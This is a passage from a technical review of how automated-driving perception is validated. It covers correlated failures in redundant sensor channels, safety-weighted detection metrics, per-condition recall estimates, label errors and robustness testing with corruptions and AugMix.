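Dividing the joint rate by p gives the probability that the lidar misses a pedestrian the camera has missed, which is about ρ + p. With a correlation of 0.01, the lidar therefore misses about one in a hundred of the pedestrians the camera missed. At that correlation, adding the lidar cannot reduce the miss rate by more than a factor of 100, however good the two channels become.

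The saving in test data has the same ceiling. At ρ = 0.01, Gottschalk and colleagues' low estimate falls from 1.5 trillion frames to 15 billion, or to 36.9 billion with separate test sets and the correction for two tests. Labelling those frames would still cost about 28 billion euros. For the limit of one miss in five million encounters, the two test sets together grow from 16,500 encounters at ρ = 0 to about 370,000 at ρ = 0.01. At ρ = 0.5, they would need 18 million, more than the 15 million for a direct test.

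### The data needed to prove a low correlation

A team that wants to use the product rule has to show that the correlation is low. The obvious method is to collect encounters in which the camera missed a pedestrian and count how often the lidar missed the same one. Let s be the share of the camera's misses that the lidar repeats, so that the system's miss rate is s × p. By the zero-failure formula, confirming s at 95% confidence takes about 3/s camera misses, none of them repeated by the lidar. Each camera miss takes on average 1/p encounters to find, so the test needs

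3/s × 1/p = 3/(s × p)

encounters. This is the zero-failure formula for the complete system. For example, if s is 1% and the camera misses one pedestrian in 50,000, the tester needs 300 camera misses and therefore 15 million encounters, exactly as many as for a direct test.

Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the statistical error of an estimated correlation. Even if the true correlation is zero, showing that it is as small as the product rule requires takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system. Redundancy therefore saves test data only if the evidence for a low correlation comes from another source, such as sensor physics or experiments that deliberately provoke failures.

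### Measured correlations between neural networks

To measure the correlation in practice, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers on two public datasets, EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They varied the training data, the architecture and the method for setting the initial weights, and ran each combination ten times.

| Training data of the pair | EMNIST: ρ | EMNIST: accuracy | CIFAR10: ρ | CIFAR10: accuracy |
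|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | 0.71 | 91% | 0.73–0.74 | 72% |
| Different images | 0.57–0.58 | 90% | 0.65–0.66 | 66% |

Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation between their errors somewhat, while changing the architecture or initial weights made almost no difference. When trained on different letters, each EMNIST network was wrong on about 10% of the test images. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 1% of the images, but a correlation of 0.58 implies about 6.5%.

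The researchers also sorted the test images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the most confident group, the correlation between their errors was close to 1, so when one network was wrong, the other almost always was too. In the least confident group, it was between 0.23 and 0.45. Wrong labels may explain part of this pattern, because two networks that correctly read a mislabelled letter both count as wrong. The result is still a problem for a safety argument, because confident errors are also the ones that pass a confidence threshold.

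Training the networks to disagree helped only slightly. The researchers added a penalty that pushed each network away from the other's wrong answers. On EMNIST, a moderate penalty reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A very strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3 but also cut the networks' average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

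Larger committees had the same problem. Five EMNIST networks were each right on 91% of the images. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on 99.4%, but the measured figure was 92%. All five were wrong on about 4% of the images, whereas independent errors would have coincided on six in a million.

Giving the networks different inputs worked better. In a test with three-dimensional digits (3D-MNIST), five networks each saw the digit from a different angle, and the average correlation between their errors fell to 0.24. All five were wrong on about 3% of the digits, compared with the 0.09% expected if their errors were independent. This correlation still limits the benefit of a second channel to about a factor of four, and the individual networks were right only 70 to 82% of the time.

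The 2021 experiments used small networks and toy data. Their error rates were hundreds or thousands of times higher than would be acceptable in a driving system, and a modern detector with a camera, lidar and radar might do better or worse. But the experiments show that training networks separately does not guarantee that their errors will be independent.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) extends the measurement of shared errors from whole images to individual objects. Nagao and Machida combined several object detectors, or images from several cameras, on a car in the driving simulator CARLA. For each combination, they calculated the share of objects that at least one detector gets right (coverage) and the share that all of them get right (certainty). If two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle and neither finds a dog,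 coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. No voting rule can do better than the coverage, because voting cannot recover an object that every detector missed.

Coverage falls as the correlation ρ between the detectors' errors rises. Two detectors that are each wrong on 10% of objects have a coverage of 99% if their errors are independent, 94.5% at ρ = 0.5 and 90% if they always make the same errors. Nagao and Machida used the measures to choose detectors that compensate for each other's errors, and found that results for pairs can guide the choice of a third. A camera-only simulator cannot measure how often a real camera and a real lidar miss the same pedestrian, and published figures for this are hard to find.

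### Separate sensor channels in production designs

The best-known case for separate channels comes from Mobileye, an Israeli developer of driver-assistance and self-driving technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a target of at most one safety-critical sensing mistake per billion hours. It proposes three subsystems based on different technologies, with the majority deciding whether a situation is dangerous. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability p and reports a non-existent one with probability p, the probability that the majority makes either mistake is at most

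6 × c × p²

where c is the factor by which joint failures may exceed the product of the individual rates. On this basis, the paper reduces the required test data from about 10⁹ examples to about 10⁵ per subsystem.

The factor c is approximately 1 + ρ/p, so it allows for less correlation than it appears to. For p = 10⁻⁵ and a correlation of only 0.01, c is about 1,000, and the bound rises to 6 × 10⁻⁷, or 600 times the target. Reducing the required testing from 10⁹ to 10⁵ therefore requires a correlation far below any in the classifier experiments.

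Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes a later design with two channels, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar. Each builds a complete model of the surroundings, and Mobileye has built development cars that drive on either channel alone. The page says that validating a channel takes tens of thousands of hours of data, compared with hundreds of millions for a design that fuses the sensor data before building a model. Mobileye's *AV safety demands True Redundancy* gives the second figure as "millions". The company says it can also validate later updates to each channel with the smaller amount of data.

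The square-root rule predicts the larger saving. Confirming a limit of one failure in 100 million hours takes 300 million hours of driving without a failure, while confirming the rule's limit for each channel, one failure in 10,000 hours, takes 30,000. If the correlation between the channels' hourly failures were 0.01, each channel would need about three million hours. Mobileye's figures are the company's expectations of how much data it will need, and they don't include a measured correlation.

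BMW used three channels in its first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains the principle with a simplified design. Radar, camera and lidar channels each track objects and check the safety distance, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two of them request it.

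In an example with invented numbers, the three channels miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. After a cautious adjustment for the small sample, the estimated miss rates are about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the failures are independent, the two-out-of-three rule misses 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of pedestrians. Testing the combined system directly would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss to support the same estimate. A correlation of 0.01 between the failures of each pair of channels could raise the combined miss rate about sixfold. Werling and colleagues present independence only as a first approximation, and then model the conditions that affect several channels together.

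### Shared causes of failure

Two channels can have correlated failures even if neither influences the other. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 in clear air and one in ten in dense fog, their misses are independent within each condition, and one encounter in 1,000 takes place in fog. Averaged over all encounters, each channel misses about 2 pedestrians in 10,000. Multiplying these rates, as if the misses were independent overall, gives 4 joint misses per 100 million encounters. But joint misses in fog alone occur in 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all encounters, or one in 100,000, which is 250 times as many. The correlation between the two channels' misses is about 0.05.

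The 2017 Mobileye paper argues that a camera and a lidar fail in different ways in bad weather. The camera may miss a real object, while the lidar may report a false one because particles in the air reflect its pulses. This is a good reason to count misses and false alarms separately, but bad weather is still a common cause of failure. Fog also weakens the lidar pulses that return from a distant pedestrian, so both sensors can miss the same person.

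Engineers can deal with a known shared cause of misses, such as dense fog, by estimating miss rates separately for each condition or by excluding that condition from the operational design domain. Werling and colleagues estimate each channel's performance within a specific hazardous scenario for this reason. Their example is stationary objects, which radar and lidar software can both struggle to distinguish from the background. They also advise keeping a weak influence in the model if it affects several channels, because it may have a large effect on the joint miss rate.

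Faults outside the sensors can also make channels fail together. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), software faults can freeze or delay data before fusion, and a calibration fault can shift the reported positions of objects while every sensor appears healthy. In a two-out-of-three system, such an offset could make two channels wrongly place a pedestrian outside the lane.

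Channels can also share errors because of how they are trained. In Werling and colleagues' example, the developers train the three networks on independent datasets and check the training tools for errors. Independent datasets protect against a gap in one dataset, but not against an omission in labelling instructions that all three share. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a stronger separation, in which a voter compares several AI models and a separate path without AI serves as a fallback. The fallback has no training data in common with the models, but neither can detect a pedestrian whom a parked van hides from every sensor on the car.

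### Voting and false alarms

The product rule for misses assumes that the car accepts a detection from any channel, so it also accepts every channel's false alarms. The table compares voting rules for channels that each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and raise a false alarm in one in 10,000 situations without a pedestrian.

| Rule for braking | Misses, ρ = 0 | Misses, ρ = 0.01 | False alarms, ρ = 0 |
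|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 10⁻⁴ | – | 10⁻⁴ |
| Either of two | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Both of two | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Two of three | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | up to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Requiring two channels to agree produces almost twice as many misses as using one channel. The majority rule reduces both misses and false detections, which is why Mobileye's 2017 paper and BMW's simplified design use it. However, it needs a third channel, and any of the three pairs of channels could fail together.

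A car has far more opportunities for false alarms than for misses because most of its driving involves no pedestrian in its path. Suppose each of three channels wrongly requests emergency braking once in 10,000 kilometres. If any one channel can stop the car, the car brakes needlessly about every 3,300 kilometres, or four to five times a year if it covers 15,000 kilometres. On a motorway, each of these stops could cause a rear-end collision. Developers may then raise the confidence thresholds, which increases every channel's miss rate.

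A second sensor can expose a false detection more easily than a miss. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) calls false negatives "silent" because another sensor can check a reported object, but a missed object triggers no check. To catch misses, the lidar therefore has to search the whole scene itself, as each channel does in the Mobileye and BMW designs.

Channels that differ enough to fail separately also disagree about harmless details. One may place a parked car slightly further to the left than another does, or detect a distant cyclist a few frames earlier. *The Safety Shell* (2023), in its review of earlier architectures, names this as the main drawback of an approach similar to majority voting, because many insignificant differences can trigger the fallback channel and stop the vehicle. Comparing braking requests instead of object lists should avoid some of these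 stops, since a small difference in an object's position rarely changes whether the vehicle has to brake, although it can when the object is near the edge of the lane.

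## Estimating perception performance from limited data

Calculations for redundant channels start from a miss rate for each channel. Developers must estimate that rate from labelled recordings, which are expensive to produce and contain few people in fog or at dusk. They often summarise the result in a single score that researchers adopted to rank detectors in benchmark competitions, but this score can rise while the detector becomes more dangerous.

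### Average precision and mean overlap

The standard score for object detectors is mean average precision (mAP). To calculate it, a tester takes all detections of one class and lowers the confidence threshold step by step, computing precision (the share of detections that match a real object) and recall at each step. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes. Testers also report the mean IoU, the average overlap between matched boxes and the annotators' boxes. A missed pedestrian has no matched box, so misses do not affect this average.

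Suppose a test set contains ten pedestrians. Two stand in the lane at dusk, 15 metres ahead of the car, and eight walk on the pavement in daylight, 50 metres away. Neither of the two detectors under test produces false positives.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| People found in the lane at dusk | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| People found on the pavement in daylight | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| IoU of each box | 0.65 | 0.80 |
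| Average precision, minimum IoU 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average precision, minimum IoU 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Mean IoU | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Detector B misses both people the car might hit, yet it equals or beats detector A on all three scores. Average precision counts every miss equally, and eight of the ten pedestrians walk in daylight, so missing everyone at dusk lowers it by only a fifth. The overlap threshold distorts the comparison further, because at a minimum IoU of 0.7 all of detector A's boxes count as false positives, even though a planner that received them would brake for the two people in the lane.

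The threshold is a convention, and *Uncompromising Spatial Constraints* (*USC*, 2022) cites surveys that found more than ten variants of the mAP calculation. The benchmark for nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, matches boxes by the distance between their centres instead of their overlap. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) explains that this treats small objects more fairly, because a slight position error can reduce a pedestrian's IoU to zero.

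IoU also ignores the direction of an error. Suppose a parked car occupies the stretch from 10 to 14 metres ahead. One detector places it from 9 to 13 metres and another from 11 to 15. Both boxes have an IoU of 0.6, but the second leads the planner to expect a metre of free road that does not exist. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use an ego-centric IoU that gives each part of the object a weight of

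(distance to the object's centre / distance to that part)^α

With α = 2, the box that is too near scores about 0.65 and the box that is too far about 0.55.

### Measures that weight errors by danger

Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, separate the errors a car can still catch from those it cannot. An output counts as certain if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and the car switches to a fallback for every uncertain output. This leads to two rates:

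remaining accuracy rate (RAR) = certain and correct outputs / all outputs

remaining error rate (RER) = certain but wrong outputs / all outputs

If 930 of 1,000 outputs are certain and correct, 4 are certain and wrong, and 66 are uncertain, the RAR is 93% and the RER is 0.4%. A higher threshold lowers the RER but also the RAR, because the car falls back more often. In a test on handwritten digits, a suitable threshold cut the RER from 0.3% to below 0.1% with only a slight loss.

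Both rates assume that the fallback works whenever confidence is low. They also need an adjustment for pedestrian detection, because Henne and colleagues tested image classifiers, which produce an answer for every image. A detector may produce no box, and therefore no confidence score, for a person it misses. Testers have to count each such miss as a high-confidence error, or the RER will leave out the worst misses.

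Other measures give each object a weight. If the pedestrians in the invented test set are weighted in inverse proportion to their distance, recall is 0.86 for detector A and 0.55 for detector B. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) bases the weight on the present distance between the car and the object, the closest distance they would reach, and the time until they reach it. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes the resulting versions of recall and precision, in which each quantity contributes nothing beyond a certain limit. If all eight people on the pavement are beyond the limits, weighted recall is 1 for detector A and 0 for detector B.

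Such weights depend on a forecast of how the car and the object will move. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb gets a low weight if she is forecast to stay there, but she may step out a second later. A developer who sets the limits too tightly also removes dangerous misses from the score.

Some measures combine more factors. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) includes the time a system takes to detect an object. In its 3D detection and tracking evaluation, two results differ more in safety score (0.47 and 0.19) than in precision (0.50 and 0.43). *EPSM* (2025) adds lane detection, which matters because a misplaced lane boundary can make a correctly detected pedestrian appear to be outside the car's path.

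A miss can also be expressed as the braking it makes necessary. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate the deceleration that would avoid a collision in each frame of a miss and take the highest value. For a stationary object it is

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

where v is the car's speed, R the distance and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. In the earlier courier example, the car travels at 15 metres per second. If the tracker confirms the courier after 1.2 seconds, the last frame without him is at 43.5 metres and requires 2.9 metres per second squared. If it confirms him after 2.7 seconds, that frame is at 21 metres and requires 6.8. Kaul and colleagues call a miss critical from 4 metres per second squared upwards.

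They applied this measure, and a matching one for the speed lost to phantom objects, to three perception systems on two public datasets. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds. On nuScenes, a system that combined lidar and camera produced 454 critical phantom cars, compared with 4,816 for a lidar-only system, but it had more critical misses (919 against 696). A single score would hide this trade-off, though part of the trade-off may come from using the same confidence threshold for differently calibrated detectors.

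The counts of critical errors are upper limits. The calculation includes any object that could physically reach the automated car, regardless of lanes, and about 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were off its path. Matching also inflates the counts, because a detection 2.1 metres from the real object counts as a miss under the study's 2-metre rule even if a planner could cope with the error. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the measures to find errors worth examining, not for certification.

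Planner-based measures avoid explicit weights. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) runs a trained planner twice, once with the real objects and once with the detected ones. Each run produces a probability distribution over the car's future positions, and the score adds up how far the two distributions diverge:

PKL = Σ D_KL( p(position | real objects) ‖ p(position | detected objects) )

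The sum covers a series of future moments, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Missing a pedestrian the planner would have braked for raises the score, but missing one behind a fence hardly changes it. The measure treats the planner's response to the real objects as correct, so it cannot reveal a planner that ignores people at the kerb. As *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out, the scores also depend on the planner, so testers should compare only scores obtained with the same planner.

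### Comparison with collisions in simulation

If a safety-weighted measure works, detectors that score well on it should cause fewer collisions. Schreier and colleagues tested this with 16 lidar detectors (eight designs, each at two stages of training). They put each detector into the same driving software and drove 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. Liao and colleagues report correlations from their own earlier simulations. The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with collisions, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

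| Measure | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Average precision weighted by inverse distance | 0.96 | – |
| nuScenes score combined with USC | – | 0.93 |
| Average difference between planned paths | 0.77 | – |

The nuScenes Detection Score combines average precision with errors in position, size, orientation and speed. The USC measure checks whether a box covers the object as seen from the car and does not place it too far away. In both studies, a measure that accounts for the car's viewpoint had the highest correlation. The planner-based measure did worse than plain average precision, which is surprising because it is closest to the driving task. But Schreier and colleagues used a simple difference between planned paths, so the result does not show how well PKL would do.

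Sixteen detectors are too few to distinguish between measures with similar correlations. Even if all 16 were independent, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.90 would run from about 0.74 to 0.97, which includes the value for the distance-weighted version. All 16 also ran with the same planner, and another planner might react badly to different errors. A strong correlation shows only that a measure can rank detectors, and provides no way to convert a score into a miss rate per encounter, especially one as low as one in five million.

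In the more recent experiment, Liao and colleagues trained SparseDrive, a network that performs both perception and planning, to reduce errors in the ego-centric IoU. Its collision rate on nuScenes fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. Its nuScenes Detection Score, the standard measure, also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a developer choosing between the two versions by that score would have picked the one with more collisions.

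That collision rate comes from recorded scenes in which other road users cannot react to the car. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight planning methods' scores on recordings with their driving in simulation. A composite score correlated strongly with simulated driving quality (0.90), but its collision component correlated only weakly to moderately (0.45) because nearly all the methods scored close to the maximum on it. The study used other datasets and did not test perception measures, but it is a reason to repeat the SparseDrive comparison in simulation.

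### Recall in each driving condition

A team can calculate its chosen measure separately for each driving condition. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) did this in *CUBICS* for YOLOv12, a detection network designed for speed, using BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 annotated driving images. They sorted the 10,000 validation images by weather and time of day and treated each labelled person as one trial.

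| Condition | People found | People missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.227 |

The pooled recall from 24,650 people is almost the same as the recall in clear daylight, even though recall in fog is much lower. The 22 people in fog make up less than a thousandth of the data, so detecting all of them would have raised the pooled recall by only 0.0007.

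To estimate recall in service, the team weights the recall in each condition by the operational profile, as in the earlier example of two cities. Suppose a car meets 80% of people in clear daylight, 18% on rainy nights and 2% in fog at dawn or dusk. The expected recall is then 0.629. If the shares are instead 60%, 30% and 10%, it falls to 0.587.

Reweighting also magnifies the statistical uncertainty from rare conditions. In the second case, the 22 people in fog account for about half of the estimate's variance. Labelling 200 more people in fog would reduce the estimate's standard error by about a quarter, assuming the recall stays the same, whereas labelling 20,000 more in clear daylight would reduce it by about 5%.

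### Subjective opinions

A recall of 0.227 from 22 people looks as exact on paper as 0.650 from 4,242. Subjective logic, a form of probability calculus, avoids this by splitting a judgement into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. If the detector found r people and missed s, the subjective opinion that it finds a person is

b = r / (r + s + W)

d = s / (r + s + W)

u = W / (r + s + W)

W is the weight of the prior assumption, normally 2, and the three parts add up to 1. The expected recall is

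E = b + a × u

where a is the base rate, the recall that engineers would assume without any data. For the people in fog, b is 5/24 = 0.208, d is 17/24 = 0.708 and u is 2/24 = 0.083. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected recall is 0.25.

Each opinion corresponds to a beta distribution, a standard probability distribution for an unknown proportion. For the fog data, 95% of this distribution lies between about 0.10 and 0.44. If the 22 people were independent trials, the detector would almost certainly be worse in fog than in clear daylight, but the size of the difference would be uncertain. Even if the detector had found all 22, the data would have supported only a miss rate below about 13%.

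The base rate matters most where data are scarce. When Herd and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected recall in fog rose from 0.217 to 0.283, but the expected recall in clear daylight changed only in the fourth decimal place. In the most extreme case, the data contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The uncertainty is then 0.67 and the expected recall 0.33. Plain recall would be zero, which would suggest that the detector never finds trucks in such conditions.

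### The 21-fold increase in uncertainty

Herd and colleagues then combined the opinions for all conditions, weighting each by how often its condition occurs in the dataset. The expected recall stayed at 0.653, but the uncertainty rose from the pooled value of 0.000081 to 0.00174, a factor of about 21. For other classes, the factor ranged from 15 for bicycles to 25 for cars.

Since u is roughly 2 divided by the number of observations, the combined opinion is as uncertain as a test with about 1,150 people instead of 24,650. The 95% interval extends almost 3 percentage points on either side of the estimate instead of 0.6, so it becomes about 5 times wider when u becomes 21 times larger.

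Herd and colleagues attribute the increase in uncertainty to conditions with little data and to uncertainty about how often each condition occurs. But much of the increase may come from the number of conditions, because each one starts with its own prior weight of 2. A condition with n of the N people has an uncertainty of about 2/n and a weight of n/N, so it adds about 2/N to the average, as much as the uncertainty of the entire pooled opinion. Five kinds of weather and three times of day make 15 conditions, which would raise the uncertainty about 15-fold even if every condition had plenty of data. Dividing the same images more finely would raise it further.

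The factor of 21 therefore does not measure how overconfident the pooled estimate is. If the images were sampled at random from service and the people in them were independent, the ordinary pooled interval would be correct for the average recall, however much recall varied with the weather. A wider interval is a sensible precaution because BDD100K may not match the roads where the car will drive, but Herd and colleagues did not check either interval against new recordings. The separate opinions are more useful to a developer, who can use them to exclude fog from the ODD or to collect more data in fog.

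### Images in the wrong weather category

All these estimates depend on assigning each image to the right condition. In service, the weather may be uncertain, so Herd and colleagues divide each observation among the possible conditions. If the car fails to detect a person when rain is 80% probable, the count of missed detections rises by 0.8 for rain and by 0.2 for dry weather.

In a test of how wrongly assigned results affect the estimates, up to half of the clear-daytime results were moved into one of two harder conditions, snowy nights or fog at dawn. The expected recall on snowy nights rose only moderately, because that condition already had plenty of data. In fog at dawn, even a small share of wrongly assigned results had a visible effect.

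The fog estimate is so sensitive that adding one per cent of the clear-daytime results in the table to the fog data doubles the expected recall from 0.25 to 0.50. That one per cent is 42 people, of whom the detector found about 27. With them, the totals are 32 people found and 32 missed.

Herd and colleagues report that uncertainty increases with the share of wrongly assigned results, and they conclude that such mistakes do not lead to overconfidence. But their formula implies that they do in the condition that receives the results, because u can only fall as the counts grow. In this calculation, u falls from 0.083 to 0.030 even though the estimate becomes less accurate. Testers should therefore check the weather category of every image in a rare condition by hand, which takes little time for a few dozen images.

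### Dependent trials, coarse conditions and wrong labels

The formula for an opinion treats every person as an independent trial, but people in the same image share the same light, fog and camera settings. Statisticians can estimate how many independent trials a sample is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the average number of people per image and ρ the correlation between their outcomes. If the 22 people in fog came from five images and ρ were 0.5, they would be worth about eight independent trials, and the uncertainty would be 0.2 instead of 0.083. The pooled data have the same problem, because 24,650 people in at most 10,000 images means at least 2.5 per image on average.

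Resampling avoids having to estimate ρ. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole scenes 2,000 times, so the variation between resamples includes the dependence between frames in the same scene. With only five images, however, no statistical method can show how the detector performs in the many kinds of fog missing from the test set.

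Weather and time of day are also coarse categories. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster within them, for example around dark clothing at night. A team could add clothing, distance and occlusion as further dimensions, but the number of conditions grows quickly. Ten dimensions with three values each make 59,049 conditions, more than twice the number of people in the test. Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical models, in which related conditions share data. These models need fewer images but assume that the related conditions are similar. Teams also need separate methods to find unlisted conditions in which perception performs poorly.

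Label errors can make a detector look worse or better than it is. If annotators mark a poster as a pedestrian, a detector that correctly ignores it appears to have missed someone. In the earlier example with two redundant channels, each channel was allowed to miss at most one pedestrian in 2,200 encounters. If one label in 1,000 marks a person who isn't there, even a perfect detector appears to exceed that limit.

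Omitted labels have the opposite effect. Suppose annotators overlook 2% of the people in a test set, mostly small figures in dark clothes. If the detector misses 5% of the labelled people and 60% of the unlabelled ones, its true miss rate is 6.1%, but the test shows 5%. When the detector finds someone the annotators overlooked, the test records a false positive.

Testers usually notice false labels first, because they review the apparent misses and correct those caused by a bad label. This lowers the measured miss rate but does not reveal people whom both the annotators and the detector overlooked. To find them, the team needs a reference independent of the labeled images, such as a roadside sensor observing the same scene. A second group of annotators helps less, since they may overlook the same dark figures.

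### What a test report has to state

Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, found no common method for testing perception on real roads. They organise a test around a criterion, a metric, a set of scenarios and a reference that supplies the correct result. They also note that UL 4600 requires false negative and false positive rates as evidence but leaves the test method to the manufacturer. These errors must be defined before they can be counted, and *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) deals only with that step.

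The following table lists the information an assessor needs before treating a score as evidence. The examples use the pedestrian contract from the earlier section.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than one miss in 2,200 encounters |
| System | Software version, confidence threshold, with or without tracking |
| Unit | Encounter, not frame |
| Relevant people | At least 1 metre tall, up to 60 metres ahead, at least half visible |
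| Matching rule | Position error of at most 0.3 metres sideways and 5% in distance |
| Conditions | Encounters and misses in each, and how testers selected the recordings |
| Operational profile | Share of each condition in service, with source and date |
| Reference | Origin of the labels, with estimated rates of false and omitted ones |
| Separation of data | No recording drive used for both training and testing |
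| Uncertainty | 95% interval from resampling whole drives |

The recall of 0.653 in CUBICS would not yet be evidence for this contract. It was measured per image rather than per encounter, and the paper does not state the overlap or confidence threshold used to count detections. The test was also not limited to people within a certain distance, so many of the misses may be distant people whom the contract excludes. The study was meant to demonstrate a method, but a developer would have to resolve these problems before using the number in a safety argument.

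The team also has to fix these choices before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick the ones that give the higher figure. In the invented test set, raising only the minimum overlap from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers detector A's average precision from 0.8 to 0.

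## Finding and reducing weaknesses during development

Measuring recall separately for each condition can show that a detector misses most people in fog, but not whether the cause is weak contrast or a shortage of foggy training images. Developers therefore test each suspected cause separately, try a remedy, and repeat the test on the retrained detector.

### Corruption tests

Engineers test a detector for brittleness by using software to add noise, blur, rain, fog or snow to labelled recordings. Pedestrians stay in the same place, so the existing bounding boxes remain valid, and one labelled image yields dozens of test cases. In many benchmarks, each corruption has a severity from 1 to 5.

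*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu et al., 2019) cites an increase in the error rate of image classifiers from 22% on ordinary photographs to 64% on corrupted ones. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) describes tests of two networks, one that recognises stop signs and one that assigns a class to each pixel of a railway scene.

| Network | Measure | Original images | Corrupted images |
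|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | Miss rate | 3.3% | 32.6% (snow) |
| Railway scenes | Mean IoU | 57.7% | 43.9% (fog) |
| Railway scenes | Mean IoU | 57.9% | 4.8% (random noise) |

The noise made the railway network almost useless, but this matters only if a real camera can produce that much noise. A severity grade has no physical unit, so engineers have to connect it to the ODD and the sensor. For noise, they can point the production camera at an unchanging scene at night and measure how much each pixel fluctuates. For fog, a simple physical model gives the share of an object's contrast that remains at distance d:

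contrast remaining = e^(−3d/V)

V is the visibility, the distance at which about 5% of the contrast remains. If the ODD permits driving at visibilities down to 200 metres, a pedestrian 60 metres away retains 41% of the contrast in the worst permitted fog. At a visibility of 50 metres, only 3% remains, so a failure in that test lies outside the ODD. A test at 500 metres leaves 70%, which is too easy to represent the worst permitted fog.

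Rain facilities have a similar problem, because the intensity set on the equipment may not correspond to natural rain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) recommends comparing the artificial rain with real rain, then checking whether the perception results follow the same pattern in both.

Recent benchmarks cover lidar as well as cameras. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) uses 27 corruptions for the two sensors. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) also simulates damaged equipment by cutting the number of lidar beams from 32 to as few as one and the number of cameras from six to one. In other tests, it applies fog, snow or motion blur to both sensors at the same severity grade. Such tests are important for redundant channels because their joint failures often have a shared cause.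 However, grade 3 fog for a camera may not represent the same conditions as grade 3 fog for a lidar.

*FogDrive* (2026) is a simulated dataset that applies three calibrated fog densities to camera and lidar data. Its first version labels only four-wheeled vehicles, so developers cannot yet use it to test pedestrian detection.

### Robust training with AugMix

The obvious remedy is to train the network on corrupted images. However, Hendrycks and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which networks memorised the particular distortions they saw, so that training with one kind of blur did not help with another. Their method, AugMix, uses random mixtures to make memorisation harder. For each training image, the software

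1. creates three altered copies, each with one to three simple operations, such as a slight rotation or a reduction in the number of colours
2. blends the three copies using random weights
3. blends the result with the original image, again in random proportions
4. repeats these steps to produce another mixture.

The network then processes the original and both mixtures. Training minimises the usual classification loss L plus a penalty for inconsistent answers:

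L(p_orig, y) + λ × JS(p_orig; p_mix1; p_mix2)

Here y is the correct label, each p is the network's probability distribution over the classes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the three distributions from their mean. Suppose the network chooses between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". If it gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for the three images, JS is about 0.11. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, JS is about 0.001. The penalty pushes the network towards making the same prediction for all three images.

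Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on small photographs using 15 types of corruption, and excluded operations that overlapped with these corruptions from the training. The table gives average error rates on the corrupted images for four network designs.

| Training method | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.0% | 55.6% |
| Cutout (blanking out part of each image) | 30.2% | 56.1% |
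| Adversarial training (images altered to mislead the network) | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| AugMix | 12.5% | 38.3% |

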